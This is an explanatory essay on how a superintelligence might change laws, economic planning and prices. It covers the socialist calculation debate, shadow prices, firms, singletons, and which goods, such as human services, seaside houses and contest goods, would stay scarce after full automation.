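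Competition between countries could change laws even without special zones. If one country allows a technology and grows rich, its neighbours may have to follow or fall behind. *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* suggests that places with bans would lose investment, jobs and tax revenue to places without them. So far this hasn't happened with meat. Singapore approved the sale of cultivated chicken in 2020, and Italy banned cultivated meat three years later. The pressure was tiny because the product was expensive and barely on sale. A country would face far more pressure if a rival were doubling the speed at which it built factories or weapons every year. Competition could therefore transform armies and heavy industry long before it changed what people ate.

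### Holding change back on purpose

Legislatures can move quickly when they want to stop something. By 2026 seven American states, as well as Italy and Hungary, had banned cultivated meat before it could compete with conventional meat. A commenter on the cultivated-meat post fears that the whole European Union could follow. Italy, Hungary, Romania, France and Austria together have about 37 per cent of the EU's population, and four or more member states with over 35 per cent can block a law. But their blocking votes would keep cultivated meat off the shelves only if it needed that law's approval to be sold.

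Governments and professions have also held back AI directly. Kapoor and colleagues cite bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. These cases show that people will give up some benefit to keep an existing arrangement, but not how much. Shoppers lose almost nothing today when lab-grown chicken is banned, but patients would go abroad for a cancer cure that was banned at home.

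Stopping AI research is different from restricting its use. Dickens wants the world to stop building more advanced AI until someone knows how to make it safe. The coat shops might survive such a pause, but only because superintelligence had not arrived, as in the first of his two futures. Their survival would not show that laws and habits can withstand superintelligence. A pause would also have to include every country able to build such a system, and countries would be strongly tempted to leave. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, calls it hubris or insanity to think that building the technology carries no risk, but also calls building it one of the best ways for humanity to advance.

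Once superintelligence exists, whether a law survives depends mostly on who controls the superintelligence. A government with an obedient superintelligence could enforce a meat ban better than any government today, even by inspecting every kitchen. Enforcement like this could make traditions last much longer than they would have without AI. If nobody can give the superintelligence orders, a state legislature's votes won't matter.

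### How fast have institutions changed before?

A government that wants to change the rules can do it in months, or even overnight. East Germany switched to the West German mark on 1 July 1990, less than eight months after the Berlin Wall fell. Russia freed most prices on 2 January 1992 and began handing out privatisation vouchers that autumn. By mid-1994 it had privatised about two thirds of its industry.

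Russia privatised many of its companies in the 1990s without having working courts, honest accounts or managers who knew how to find customers. Output fell by about 40 per cent during the decade, and a few people gained control of many of the most valuable companies. An AI could draft the laws and teach the managers, but people might still take years to trust the new arrangements.

War has changed production just as quickly. American car makers stopped building civilian cars in February 1942, about two months after Pearl Harbor. Military spending rose from about 2 per cent of national output in 1940 to around 40 per cent in 1944. It helped that the factories already existed and that most Americans agreed on the goal.

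The British government announced clothes rationing on the morning of 1 June 1941, and it took effect at once. A woman who wanted a lined winter coat now needed 14 of her 66 coupons for the year as well as the money. She could still compare coats in the same shop, but she needed coupons to buy one until clothes rationing ended in 1949.

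## Could a superintelligence replace prices with a plan?

Wartime Britain rationed coats, but people still paid for them, and the factories that made them still bought wool and paid wages. A planner that used no prices at all would have to make many more decisions, including how many coats to make, who gets them, how much wool to send to each mill, and whether the mill's electricity would do more good in a hospital.

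In the socialist calculation debate, economists have argued since 1920 about whether any planner could do this well, mostly with ministries run by people in mind. A superintelligence might avoid some of those ministries' failings, but it would still have to work out the plan, find out what people want and what producers can make, and deal with anyone who gains by lying to it.

### From Mises to the computer

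The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that a state that owned every factory could not run them rationally. He imagined the state handing out coupons for food, drink and clothes. Beer drinkers would swap their soft-drink coupons for teetotallers' beer coupons, and people would eventually use money to make such swaps easier. If one cigar traded for five cigarettes, the state would learn something about what people wanted.

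But the state would own all the mines and machine tools, so nobody would trade them and they would have no prices. Mises asks how a planner would choose between using a river to make electricity and extending a coal mine. Each project takes years, and the two use different amounts of steel, concrete and labour. A private firm adds up each project's costs in money, but without prices the planner has no way to add tonnes of steel to hours of labour.

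In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange credited Mises with pointing out the problem and proposed a solution. His socialist state would keep a market for consumer goods, and a planning board would set the prices of everything the factories used. The board would raise the price of steel when it ran short and lower it when it piled up. State managers would respond to these prices as private firms do.

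Lange argued in an essay published in 1967, after his death, that computers had made even this trial and error old-fashioned. If he were answering his critics again, he wrote, he would say "so what's the trouble?" and let a computer solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a slow, pre-electronic computing device that tends to overshoot. But he admitted that some problems might be too large for any computer, and he saw no point in replacing the shops that already sold people their clothes and food.

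### A price that nobody pays

Mises's planner could not add up steel and labour because they had no prices. But a planner can calculate substitutes, called shadow prices. A shadow price is the value a plan implies for one more unit of a scarce resource, whether or not anyone pays it.

Suppose a planner has 100 machine-hours a week. A loaf of bread takes one hour and a chair takes four. The planner measures well-being as

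ln(loaves) + ln(chairs)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With this formula, each extra loaf adds less than the one before. If people already have L loaves, another adds about 1/L, and if they have C chairs, another adds about 1/C.

In the best plan, the last hour spent on bread does as much good as the last hour spent on chairs. Otherwise the planner could do better by moving an hour from one to the other. An hour of baking adds 1/L. An hour of carpentry makes a quarter of a chair, so it adds 1/(4C). These are equal when L is four times C, which means making 50 loaves and 12.5 chairs. (Somebody can finish the half chair next week.)

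One more machine-hour would add about 0.02 to well-being, which is its shadow price. Another loaf would also add 0.02 and another chair 0.08, so a chair is worth four loaves in the plan, even though nobody pays for either.

A robot can use this number to choose between methods. Suppose one in the workshop finds that it can make a chair in two hours if it uses a paste made from one loaf. The chair now costs the equivalent of three loaves instead of four, so the robot should switch. People can then have the same 50 loaves to eat and almost 17 chairs. If the paste took three loaves, the chair would cost five, and the robot should keep the old method. It can work this out without knowing who eats the bread or how anybody feels about chairs.

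Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, says that even a single mind with all the data would need numbers like these, because without them it would have to rework the whole plan after every small change. Hayek opposed central planning, but this argument applies to a planner as much as to a market. Prices can therefore remain useful as information even when nobody has to pay them. A superintelligence might give the woman her winter coat for free and still keep a precise figure for the wool's value in other uses.

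### Working out the plan

A real economy makes many more goods than bread and chairs. In a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Yuri Maltsev recalls the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joking that, with the help of computers, a fully checked and balanced plan for next year would be ready in 30,000 years.

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, makes a more careful estimate. The Soviet Union had about 12 million products in 1983, counting each size of brown shoe separately. If every relationship between those goods was a simple proportion, a good program at the time of the paper could find the best plan in a few minutes on a desktop computer. Shalizi generously assumes it would take only one second.

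But the planner has to treat the same coat in Moscow and in Smolensk as two different goods, or the plan will leave out transport. With a thousand locations, there are 12 billion goods. With the best methods Shalizi knew of, the work grows roughly as the number of goods to the power of 3.5, so a thousand times as many goods means about 30 billion times as much work. The calculation that took one second would then take about a thousand years.

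Shalizi rules out the obvious shortcuts. Accepting a rougher plan saves very little time with these methods. The planner could set only the prices and let people trade, but finding the right prices takes as much computing as finding the plan itself. Fixed costs make the problem worse. A plane has to carry its pilots and burn a good deal of fuel even if it has one passenger, and no general method can solve large problems of this kind efficiently. (Markets don't handle fixed costs perfectly either, and often end up with monopolies.)

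He calculates that ordinary improvements in chips would take about half a century to make computers 30 billion times faster. A superintelligence could build far more chips and might invent better methods, so the thousand years is not a reliable forecast. The formula's more important result is that doubling the number of different goods increases the work about elevenfold. A planner that could easily keep up with an economy making more of the same goods could still fall behind one that kept inventing products.

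A planner also doesn't have to find the best possible plan, because the market doesn't find it either. Shalizi describes Rob Axtell's result that people trading in pairs can get close to a balanced set of prices with computation that grows only as the square of the number of goods. A thousand times as many goods then takes a million times as much computation, far less than 30 billion times. Shalizi points out that this is a market economy, not a planned one. But a superintelligence could simulate the trades and then deliver the actual goods to people.

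A lack of computing power therefore probably wouldn't stop a superintelligence from replacing prices with a plan. But the simulation would be only as good as its imaginary buyers, and the planner would have to know enough to make them realistic.

### Finding out what people know and want

Hayek thought economists had been solving the wrong problem, because their equations start from complete data, which nobody has. One person knows that a ship is leaving half empty, another that a machine is standing idle, and a third that a customer has changed his mind. A planner who works from statistics loses these details, because statistics lump together things that differ in quality and place. In a market, the people who know such things can act on them at once, and they can learn the little they need to know about everybody else from prices.

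Full automation would remove much of this difficulty. A robot operating a machine can report to the planner immediately when the machine is idle. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI weakens Hayek's case because it can record know-how that previously existed only in people's heads and process far more information in one place.

Economists in the tradition of Mises and Hayek doubt that a superintelligence could replace prices with a plan. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) reports the view that no planner could foresee all the quantities, prices and innovations that a market would have produced. That may be true, but a planner could supply people well without producing the same things. Boettke and Candela (2023) make a better argument in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, which is that computing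 cannot replace competition as a way of discovering things. Dapprich and Greenwood reply in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* that advances in technology do matter for whether planning can work.

The dispute is sharpest over wants that people haven't formed yet. Lange himself observed that the television industry created the demand for television sets. A planner who asked everyone in 1900 what they wanted would not have heard about television. A superintelligence might know the woman well enough to predict, without asking, that she would love a kind of coat that nobody has ever made. If it wasn't sure, it could make twenty, lend them out and see who brought theirs back. A shop finds out in roughly the same way, but the planner wouldn't need to charge anyone. Shalizi thinks feedback from users to producers is essential, and notes that unsold stock can sometimes be as informative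 as prices. But he says that nobody has proposed a substitute for the market that is as rich and easy to use.

A planner can more easily correct its mistakes about wants that already exist. If the planner with 100 machine-hours was wrong, and people care three times as much about chairs as about bread, then with 50 loaves and 12.5 chairs they would give up bread at a rate of twelve loaves per chair. If the planner lets them swap, it will see that rate, compare it with the four loaves that could be made in place of a chair, and shift production until there are 25 loaves and 18.75 chairs. Coupon trading would have helped Mises's planner in the same way.

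Predicting what people will want doesn't help a planner choose what to make if those wants depend on its choice. Suppose everyone will come to prefer whichever of two coats the planner makes first. Even a perfect forecaster would have no reason to choose one over the other, since people will be content either way, so the planner has to bring in some aim of its own. Markets have a version of the same problem, because somebody decides what to advertise. They also weight people's wants by how much money they have, and Shalizi objects that this puts the whims of the rich above the needs of the poor.

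Mises expected socialism to be able to distribute consumer goods but fail at running factories and mines. For a superintelligence, running the factories may be easier than distributing the goods. It could run them using shadow prices, with robots reporting every idle machine, and still let people buy their own coats because that is an easy way to learn which ones they like.

### Why tell the planner the truth?

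People lie to planners. A Soviet manager who admitted that his factory could make a thousand coats risked getting a target of a thousand, so he had a reason to claim it could make fewer. Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way of dealing with this. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), on Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, explains that if planners reward managers for the number of products they make, a manager does better with ten million bad ones than with 9,999,999 excellent ones. The review adds that the bigger Soviet problem was getting the right materials to the right factories.

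Hayek had a similar worry about Lange's managers, who were supposed to follow the planning board's prices. He asked what would stop them from cheating and thought the state would need a great many inspectors. A superintelligence that ran the factories itself would have no managers to inspect.

A superintelligent planner would still have to divide goods among people who want them. Say there is one coat left. Ann would give up 30 loaves of bread for it and Ben would give up 20. If the planner gives the coat to whoever claims to want it most, both will exaggerate how much they want it.

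Now suppose the planner makes the winner give up as many loaves as the loser offered. Ann offers 30 and Ben offers 20, so Ann gets the coat and gives up 20. Ben could win by offering 31, but he would then give up 30 loaves for a coat worth only 20 to him. Neither can gain by lying under this rule, which economists call a second-price auction. It works because people can lose out by exaggerating, and a planner that relies on what people say can't replace that risk with computing power.

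The planner could give everyone the same number of points each month and let them bid for goods. This would be more equal than today's system, but the points would be a kind of money. The planner could instead watch people to work out what they need, for example by seeing who shivers at the bus stop and could use a fur-lined coat. A superintelligence might be so good at this that it never needed bids. However, it would have to observe everyone very closely, and anyone who wanted a coat would have a reason to shiver on purpose. This problem affects only goods that stay scarce, because if there were enough coats for everyone, the planner wouldn't have to choose who gets one.

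Truthful reports don't help people if the planner doesn't mean well. In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, Daron Acemoglu recalls the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He says Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, so the famine wasn't caused by a miscalculation.

### Every firm is a small planned economy

Most people with jobs already spend their working day inside a planned economy. In a coat factory, a manager decides who uses the sewing machine, and the workers don't bid for it. Shalizi quotes a story by Herbert Simon about a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The Martian would see mostly green, whether it looked at the United States or the Soviet Union.

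In 1937 Ronald Coase explained that firms exist, even where markets work well, because using a market has costs. A firm that buys buttons has to find a supplier, compare prices, agree a contract and check what arrives. It can avoid those costs by making its own buttons, but then its managers have one more task to organise, and they get worse at organising as the firm grows. Coase concluded that a firm will expand until organising one more task itself costs as much as having it done through the market.

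AI could lower both costs. Suppose finding and checking button suppliers would cost a coat maker the equivalent of £2 a coat, while managing its own button workshop costs £1.50, so it makes its own buttons. If AI cuts the cost of using the market to 20p and the cost of management to 30p, the firm will close the workshop. If AI cuts the cost of management to 10p instead, the firm will keep it. So we can't tell whether firms will grow or shrink just from knowing that AI lowers both costs.

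Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that firms will grow. In their model, a local manager and a headquarters both put in effort that no contract can specify, then bargain over the proceeds. Suppose a café's manager knows all the regulars, and that knowledge exists only in her head. The café is no use to headquarters without her, so owning it wouldn't make headquarters try any harder. She would try less hard if she didn't own it, so she should be the owner.

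Once AI can copy what the person running a café knows, headquarters could run the café without her, and it would have more reason to invest if it owned everything. The best owner is then whoever's effort matters more. AI also lets headquarters handle knowledge from many more cafés at once. In their slides, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite as early evidence that a few firms are taking a growing share of retail, finance and utilities. This is weak evidence, because chains were driving out small shops long before people used chatbots.

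In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb argues that AI could instead give local businesses knowledge that is now held centrally. In a franchise, headquarters often has the difficult knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, while the local café follows a manual. If AI gave the owner of a single café the same skills, she might not need the franchise. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge. He also argues that AI may spread quickly to small businesses and individuals, as personal computers and the internet did.

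Neither argument shows that one firm could run everything. A very large firm can still look up what electricity costs, and its planners know they are supposed to make a profit. Shalizi thinks planning works inside firms because profit is a clear and narrow goal. Mises similarly argued that publicly owned businesses could calculate their costs because private firms around them were still trading. If one firm absorbed all the others, it would have no outside prices to look up and nobody left to make a profit from. It would need its own shadow prices and some other reason to prefer one plan to another. Goldfarb says he has "quibbles" about drawing conclusions about socialism from a model of firms, and the loss of outside prices and profit seems a good reason for them.

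### One planner or many

A singleton is a single decision-maker, human or machine, that no rival can oppose. A superintelligent singleton could run the whole economy as if it were one firm, and wouldn't need a market to supply factories.

A planner that had to deal with other people's AIs would have a much harder job than Soviet planners had. A million AIs might each invent new products every hour, and each one's actions would depend on its guesses about the others. Their owners could also use them to mislead the planner far more skilfully than any factory manager could. A planner only slightly more capable than the AIs around it probably couldn't predict them. Advances in AI that improve planners can therefore also make the economy harder to plan.

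In their slides, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider a similar objection, that AI might strengthen people at the edges of an organisation as much as those at the centre. They answer "maybe", and mention emerging evidence that single AI agents do better than complicated groups of them. But that evidence is about the best way to organise AIs working on the same task, so it has little bearing on rivals. If the planner owned all the AIs, it could have them share their plans, and most of the difficulty would go away.

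Even a singleton would have to delegate some decisions. A signal can reach the other side of the Earth in a fraction of a second, but it takes between 3 and 22 minutes to get to Mars. A copy of the AI that ran a factory there would often have to act before it could get an answer from Earth. A list of shadow prices would be a compact way to tell it how much each resource was worth to the overall plan.

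If there were several superintelligences and none could defeat the others, they would have reason to trade. One might have spare electricity and another spare chips, and the rate at which they exchanged the two would be a price, even if it changed a thousand times a second.

They might also merge their aims. Suppose one AI wants forests, another wants observatories, and they control equal resources. They could bargain over each piece of land, or they could agree to build a joint planner that maximises ln(forests) + ln(observatories), just as the planner with 100 machine-hours did with loaves and chairs. If the first AI controlled three quarters of the resources, it might insist that forests count three times as much, and the joint planner would then spend three quarters of the resources on forests. This agreement would itself be a trade, but it would be the last one, because a single planner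 would then control all the resources.

Merging would bring back the problem of honesty. Either AI could gain by pretending to want more than it did, and each would have to make sure the other kept to the agreement. They might be able to inspect each other's code, which human negotiators can't do, but nobody knows whether that would be enough. If they couldn't trust each other enough to merge, they would probably go on trading and keep using prices.

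The forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) put the chance of a singleton, a single agent in control of the world, at 33 per cent. There were only 59 of them, and the question isn't due to resolve until 2050. They think it more likely than not that there will still be separate parties with something to trade. The chance that prices survive could be higher or lower than 67 per cent, though, since a singleton could keep a market and rival AIs could merge after 2050.

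## What would still be scarce enough to have a price?

Even if people go on trading, most of what they buy might cost almost nothing. Once robots do all the work, the price of a plain winter coat could fall close to the cost of the wool and electricity that go into it, while a ticket to hear a famous singer might get more expensive. Her concert is a human-intrinsic good, meaning the audience pays partly for a human's participation.

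If people want such goods enough, they could end up spending most of their money on each other's work, however many robots there are. The economist Philip Trammell concludes in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that this probably won't happen.

### How abundance moves spending

Trammell begins with the case in favour. Suppose a person's well-being is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

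where K is the amount of machine-made goods she has, L is the amount of human-provided goods, and e is about 2.718. Both parts have a ceiling. Unlimited machine-made goods would add 10 to her well-being, and unlimited human-provided goods would add only 1. She could therefore live very well without buying anything from a human.

Robots can build more robots, so K can grow without limit. But there is at most one worker per person, so we can hold L at 1. As with the planner's loaves and chairs, each good's price will be proportional to the benefit of one more unit. One more machine-made unit adds 10e^(−K), which shrinks as K grows, while one more human-provided unit always adds about 0.37.

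| Machine-made goods (K) | Benefit of one more machine-made unit | Price of a human-provided unit, in machine-made units | Share of spending on human-provided goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 810 | 99% |

When K goes from 5 to 10, people have twice as many machine-made goods, but each unit is worth 1/148 as much to them. Their spending on these goods, relative to what they spend on each other, falls to 1/74 of its old level. Relative spending on a good falls whenever doubling its supply cuts the value of one more unit by more than half.

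Spending is a poor guide to what makes people well off here. When K is 10, machine-made goods provide about 94 per cent of well-being but account for about 1 per cent of spending. Similarly, people today spend less on tap water than on things they need far less.

Human-provided goods are also a luxury in this example. Trammell calculates that when K is 5, a person with less than 38 per cent of the average budget buys none of them, a person with an average budget spends about half of it on them, and an extremely rich person spends about five sixths.

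He thinks growth models usually underrate this possibility because they lump everything the economy makes into a single "output". If people are a bottleneck in such a model, they limit the production of robots as well as concerts. But hardly anyone cares whether a human built a robot, so only the concerts need people.

Trammell asks what will happen to the labour share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages. This is separate from whether their services will have a price. A concert ticket could cost £10,000 even if concerts accounted for only £1 of every £1 million that people spent. Most of his objections are reasons to expect the labour share to fall, and they don't bear on whether workers could still charge for their services.

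### A house by the sea

Human time is one of several things that robots can't make more of. Trammell also lists natural resources, natural beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets, goods under patent and inventions that nobody can mass-produce yet. Any of these could take the place of human-provided goods in his example. They also start with about the same share of the economy. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent of American GDP, about the same as mining, and only about half of the arts figure is wages.

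Houses in desirable places are the most familiar example of something that would stay scarce. Suppose a bay has room for 1,000 houses with a sea view, and 10,000 families would like one. If every family becomes ten times richer and is willing to spend the same share of its income on a house, they all bid ten times as much, and 9,000 families still go without. Even if robots could build a house for the price of a bicycle, the bay would have no room for more. The Economist suggests that housing could absorb a lot of the wealth in a world that has superintelligence but hasn't settled space, as it already does in rich countries.

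Some of this scarcity could end. Machines could build artificial islands with plenty of new coastline. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman says housing in New York and San Francisco sells for several times what it costs to build, because the law effectively bans new building nearby. A city council could change that quickly. People also pay for city land to be near their jobs, and that reason would disappear if they had no jobs.

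But islands and new laws can't put more families on the best street in town, so a house there would still be a positional good. In a 1977 book described by The Economist, the economist Fred Hirsch argued that positional goods make up more of what people want as they get richer. People spend more time competing for these goods, and both their prices and the share of GDP spent on them rise. If Hirsch was right, explosive growth would make a house on that street more expensive than ever, even as things like coats became cheap.

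### Cheap lawyers, expensive lawsuits

People may spend just as much on legal work even when machines can produce unlimited amounts of it. Suppose two neighbours go to court over a strip of land worth £1 million, and each one's chance of winning equals her share of the total they spend on lawyers. Each does best by spending £250,000. If AI makes legal work a hundred times cheaper, each neighbour still spends £250,000 but buys a hundred times as much work, and their odds remain even.

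Trammell calls things like this contest goods, because their value depends on how much you have compared with your opponent. His other examples include weapons, hacking and computer security, marketing, political and religious persuasion, and beauty products.

How much people spend on a contest depends on what decides the winner. In a court where the stronger case wins once both sides have presented their cases properly, extra spending doesn't change the result, and legal work would shrink as a share of the economy as lawyers became plentiful. In a war that the bigger army almost always wins, neither side can safely stop spending, so the military could take a growing share of everything machines produce. The two neighbours' contest falls between these cases, and their spending stays the same.

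### Can people have enough?

Trammell accepts that people would eventually have enough of ordinary goods. He says that if everyone had warehouses full of cars, clothes and fresh food, anyone who likes concerts even slightly would prefer one concert ticket to another doubling of everything else. But he lists a few things some people might never get enough of, including extra years of life, research into new goods, and changes to the brain that let it experience more well-being at once.

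Philanthropy is his clearest example. Some utilitarians want as much happiness as possible to exist, no matter whose it is. If engineers learn to make happy artificial minds, these people will have a use for every machine anyone can build.

We can add this to his formula by supposing that everyone gets 0.01 of well-being from each unit of machine output they devote to creating such minds. They stop increasing their own consumption when K reaches about 6.9, because giving another unit away then does more for them than keeping it. Human-provided goods take 79 per cent of spending when K is 10, but only 27 per cent when K is 100 and 4 per cent when K is 1,000. Their share keeps falling towards zero as machines multiply, because the value of one more machine can't fall below 0.01.

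Few people today want to spend their fortunes like this. Trammell replies that one such person could be enough in principle, if she kept accumulating machines until she owned nearly all of them.

### Songs in Mongolia

His best argument against the concert economy is about goods that don't exist yet. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000. They notice that people are getting better at producing horses, cheese and yurts, while a song takes as much work as ever. Since nobody can use an endless number of horses, they predict that Mongolians will one day spend all their money on singers.

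A thousand years later, people still spend almost none of their income on singers. They did get enough horses, but then people invented the car and the smartphone, which no number of horses can replace.

Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50 per cent of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20 per cent now, because other companies invented hundreds of other drinks. If they had only made more 7Up, people would have tired of it, and Coke would have become more valuable by comparison.

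In the formula, new inventions raise the ceiling on what machine-made goods can do for people. Trammell writes this as

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where N grows as people or machines invent things. If N grows exactly as fast as K, the share of spending on human-provided goods is 1/(1 + K). It is then 9 per cent when K is 10 and 1 per cent when K is 100. With a fixed ceiling it was 99 per cent when K was 10.

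The answer therefore depends on whether invention keeps up with production, and the evidence from computing is mixed. The falling share of business income going to computers suggests that people were running out of valuable uses for them, but AI seems to have reversed this more recently. According to a June 2026 discussion on the Dwarkesh Podcast, an Nvidia H100 chip costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, although better chips now exist. Trammell expects superintelligent machines to be especially good at finding new uses for machines. That seems likely, but it is a guess about goods that nobody has thought of yet.

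### A free ticket that nobody wants

People also have limited time, so even a free human-made good could have no takers. Trammell says he would pay not to watch most films, including most of those he would mildly enjoy, because he has better things to do. He thinks rich people who prefer driverless taxis wouldn't ride with a human driver even for free.

He changes the formula to

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

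where L is now the fraction of her time that a person spends on human-provided goods, and N measures the quality of what machines offer. Spending all her time with humans gives her 1. Spending all of it on machine-made goods gives her N(1 − e^(−K)). As long as N(1 − e^(−K)) is greater than 1, any time she gives to a human-provided good makes her worse off.

Quality matters more than quantity here. If N is 1 or less, no amount of machine-made goods will make her give up human-provided ones. If N is 2, she gives them up as soon as K passes 0.7.

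The same applies to anything else that limits how much people can consume. Trammell mentions appetite, stamina and room in the house. A person can eat only so many dinners, and the woman can wear only one winter coat at a time. If a machine-made coat is warmer, lighter and better-looking, a hand-sewn one that comes free with it may just take up space in the wardrobe.

This is his only argument that could bring the price of a human-provided good down to zero. But the formula exaggerates the effect, because it treats every hour with humans as equally good, so people switch from spending all their time on human-provided goods to spending none. Most people would miss the first hour of human company each week much more than the fortieth. If we replace the last L with 2√L to allow for this, people cut down gradually. They spend a quarter of their time on human-provided goods when N(1 − e^(−K)),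 which measures what machines offer, is 2, and 1 per cent when it is 10.

Performers would also have better things to do, so a singer would want a good deal of money to perform unless she enjoyed it. Human-made goods might therefore survive mostly outside the market, among people who like making them, such as a grandmother who knits jumpers without being paid.

### "Humans want humans"

Trammell also wrote an essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about who would own everything in an automated economy. Ben Thompson replied in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that human work would stay valuable because a human did it. He expects people to keep preferring sex with other humans, and he thinks this would sustain an economy of courtship, because nobody will impress a partner with perfect goods that any robot can make. He also expects plentiful AI art to make human art more valuable.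 He is encouraging his daughter to become an artist, but he is also working hard to save capital for her.

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas predicts the growth of a "relational sector", in which the human is part of what the customer is buying. It includes artists, bespoke tailors, nurses, teachers, therapists, childminders and waiters. A doctor might let machines do everything except talk to the patient, and the job would still belong to this sector.

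Imas's main evidence is how people spent their money as farming became more efficient. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. People didn't spend the savings on ever more food. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over three quarters of such shifts between industries to people wanting different things as they get richer, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Rich households today also spend a larger share of their money on services provided by people. The top fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the ratio is much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education.

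Trammell answered in the comments that rich people have probably bought more human services than poor people since the Dark Ages. Everyone has become far richer since then, yet the share of spending on human performers is still tiny. Studying a medieval lord wouldn't have shown you how much an American on $40,000 a year would spend on human services, because the American can buy things the lord had never heard of.

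Imas argues instead that machine-made shirts and chairs put craftsmen out of business because most households were short of money and needed a shirt more than they needed to know who had sewn it. Once shirts cost almost nothing, he says, people can care about the maker again. He also claims less than Thompson, accepting that the labour share may fall and arguing only that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy.

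He points out that these services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. But parents who send a child to a human teacher today don't have the option of a robot teacher. The jobs show that people want teaching, nursing and meals out, but they are weak evidence of whether people would pay extra for a human once a machine could do the work better.

Shulman thinks people mostly wouldn't pay for human labour, even for childcare. He imagines a robot nanny that costs almost nothing, is funnier than any human, never loses its temper, knows what has worked for millions of other children and can handle a medical emergency at three in the morning. A human nanny would be expensive. Shulman notes that if incomes are fairly equal, parents would have to work about an hour to pay for each hour of her time.

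Every hour of one-to-one care from a person takes an hour of that person's time. A singer can perform for two thousand people at once, and a recording can reach any number. Human nannies, tutors and nurses would therefore stay expensive for as long as people wanted them, which would give people a reason to try robots instead. But a parent who could afford any robot might still not want to leave a baby with one.

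### Do people pay more for human work?

In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human than for similar work by AI, but experiments with real money have mostly not found that people do.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story written by the AI model GPT-4. They told half the readers that an AI wrote it and let the rest believe it was by a respected author. They asked each reader how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to see the ending. Only readers whose answer was at least as high as a randomly chosen price got the ending, and they paid that price rather than the amount they had named, so they had no reason to lie.

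Readers who knew about the AI rated the story a modest 0.28 standard deviations lower. But the two groups' average offers for the ending differed by only a fifth of a cent, and both groups were willing to do almost the same amount of typing to get it. Even among the 36 per cent who said they valued human writing more, knowing about the AI made no significant difference to what they offered. However, the readers answered in private and were already halfway through the story, so the experiment doesn't show what people would pay in front of their friends, or whether they would start an AI story at all.

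Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a small market of 1,025 people for computer games. Human designers, including 180 professionals from creative industries, improved simple games by instructing an AI that wrote the code. Another AI designed games without human help. On average, buyers would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI-designed games when they didn't know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. That difference is well within the range of chance, so there was no sign that buyers cared about having a human designer.

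They also didn't pay more for a human's game when they learned that the designer would get their money. This surprised the designers. Before seeing what the AI could do, amateurs expected their own games to sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals expected 17 cents more.

This is fairly strong evidence about cheap entertainment, but a weak test of Thompson's idea, because an AI also wrote the code for the "human" games and each buyer played for about a minute. Conlon and Schwardmann say their results may not apply to music or books, where a few stars dominate, or to cases where the buyer and the maker know each other.

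Imas's experiments with art gave a different result. He and Graelin Mandel had people bid for printed pictures and varied how many copies existed. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made picture and 21 per cent to the value of an AI-made one. Imas concludes that buyers see AI work as something anyone could reproduce, even when told that only one copy exists. In his earlier work with Kristof Madarasz, people would pay roughly twice as much for an object after learning that randomly chosen others couldn't have it.

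People may also value human art more when they can compare it with AI art. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports experiments from 2023 in which people valued work more highly when it was described as made by a human. According to Columbia Business School, they didn't value the same piece more highly when nobody mentioned AI. That fits Thompson's prediction about plentiful AI art, but people who say a picture is worth more may not buy it. Research by Goldberg and Lam, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, suggests that AI images substitute for human ones in commercial image markets.

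Any extra value that human-made goods have also depends on buyers knowing who made them. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyses the answers of 11,123 people who tried to tell human pictures from AI ones. They enjoyed a picture more if they believed a human had made it, yet the two pictures they most often named as their favourite were made by AI. A tailor who wanted to charge more for her own stitching would need to prove that a robot hadn't done it.

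These results fit together if people pay for a human maker when they want to own something special, but care little whether a human made the things they just want to use. A coat for keeping warm would then be like the computer game, and a coat by a famous tailor would be like the print. None of the experiments tested nursing, teaching or childcare, which matter most to Imas's argument because they employ far more people than art does.

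### The price list

The table shows what would probably happen to prices after full automation if Trammell is right that machine-made goods will keep improving faster than people tire of them, and if Imas is right that people will increasingly pay for human involvement.

| Good | If Trammell is right | If Imas is right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain winter coat | Close to the cost of materials and energy | The same |
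| Coat by a well-known tailor | Expensive, with few buyers | Expensive, with more buyers as incomes rise |
| Concert by a famous singer | Expensive, unless the audience has better things to do | Expensive |
| Human nanny, nurse or teacher | Few buyers, perhaps even at a low price | Expensive, and a large part of household spending |
| Best house by the sea | Very expensive | Very expensive |
| New invention under patent | Expensive until rivals can copy it | The same |
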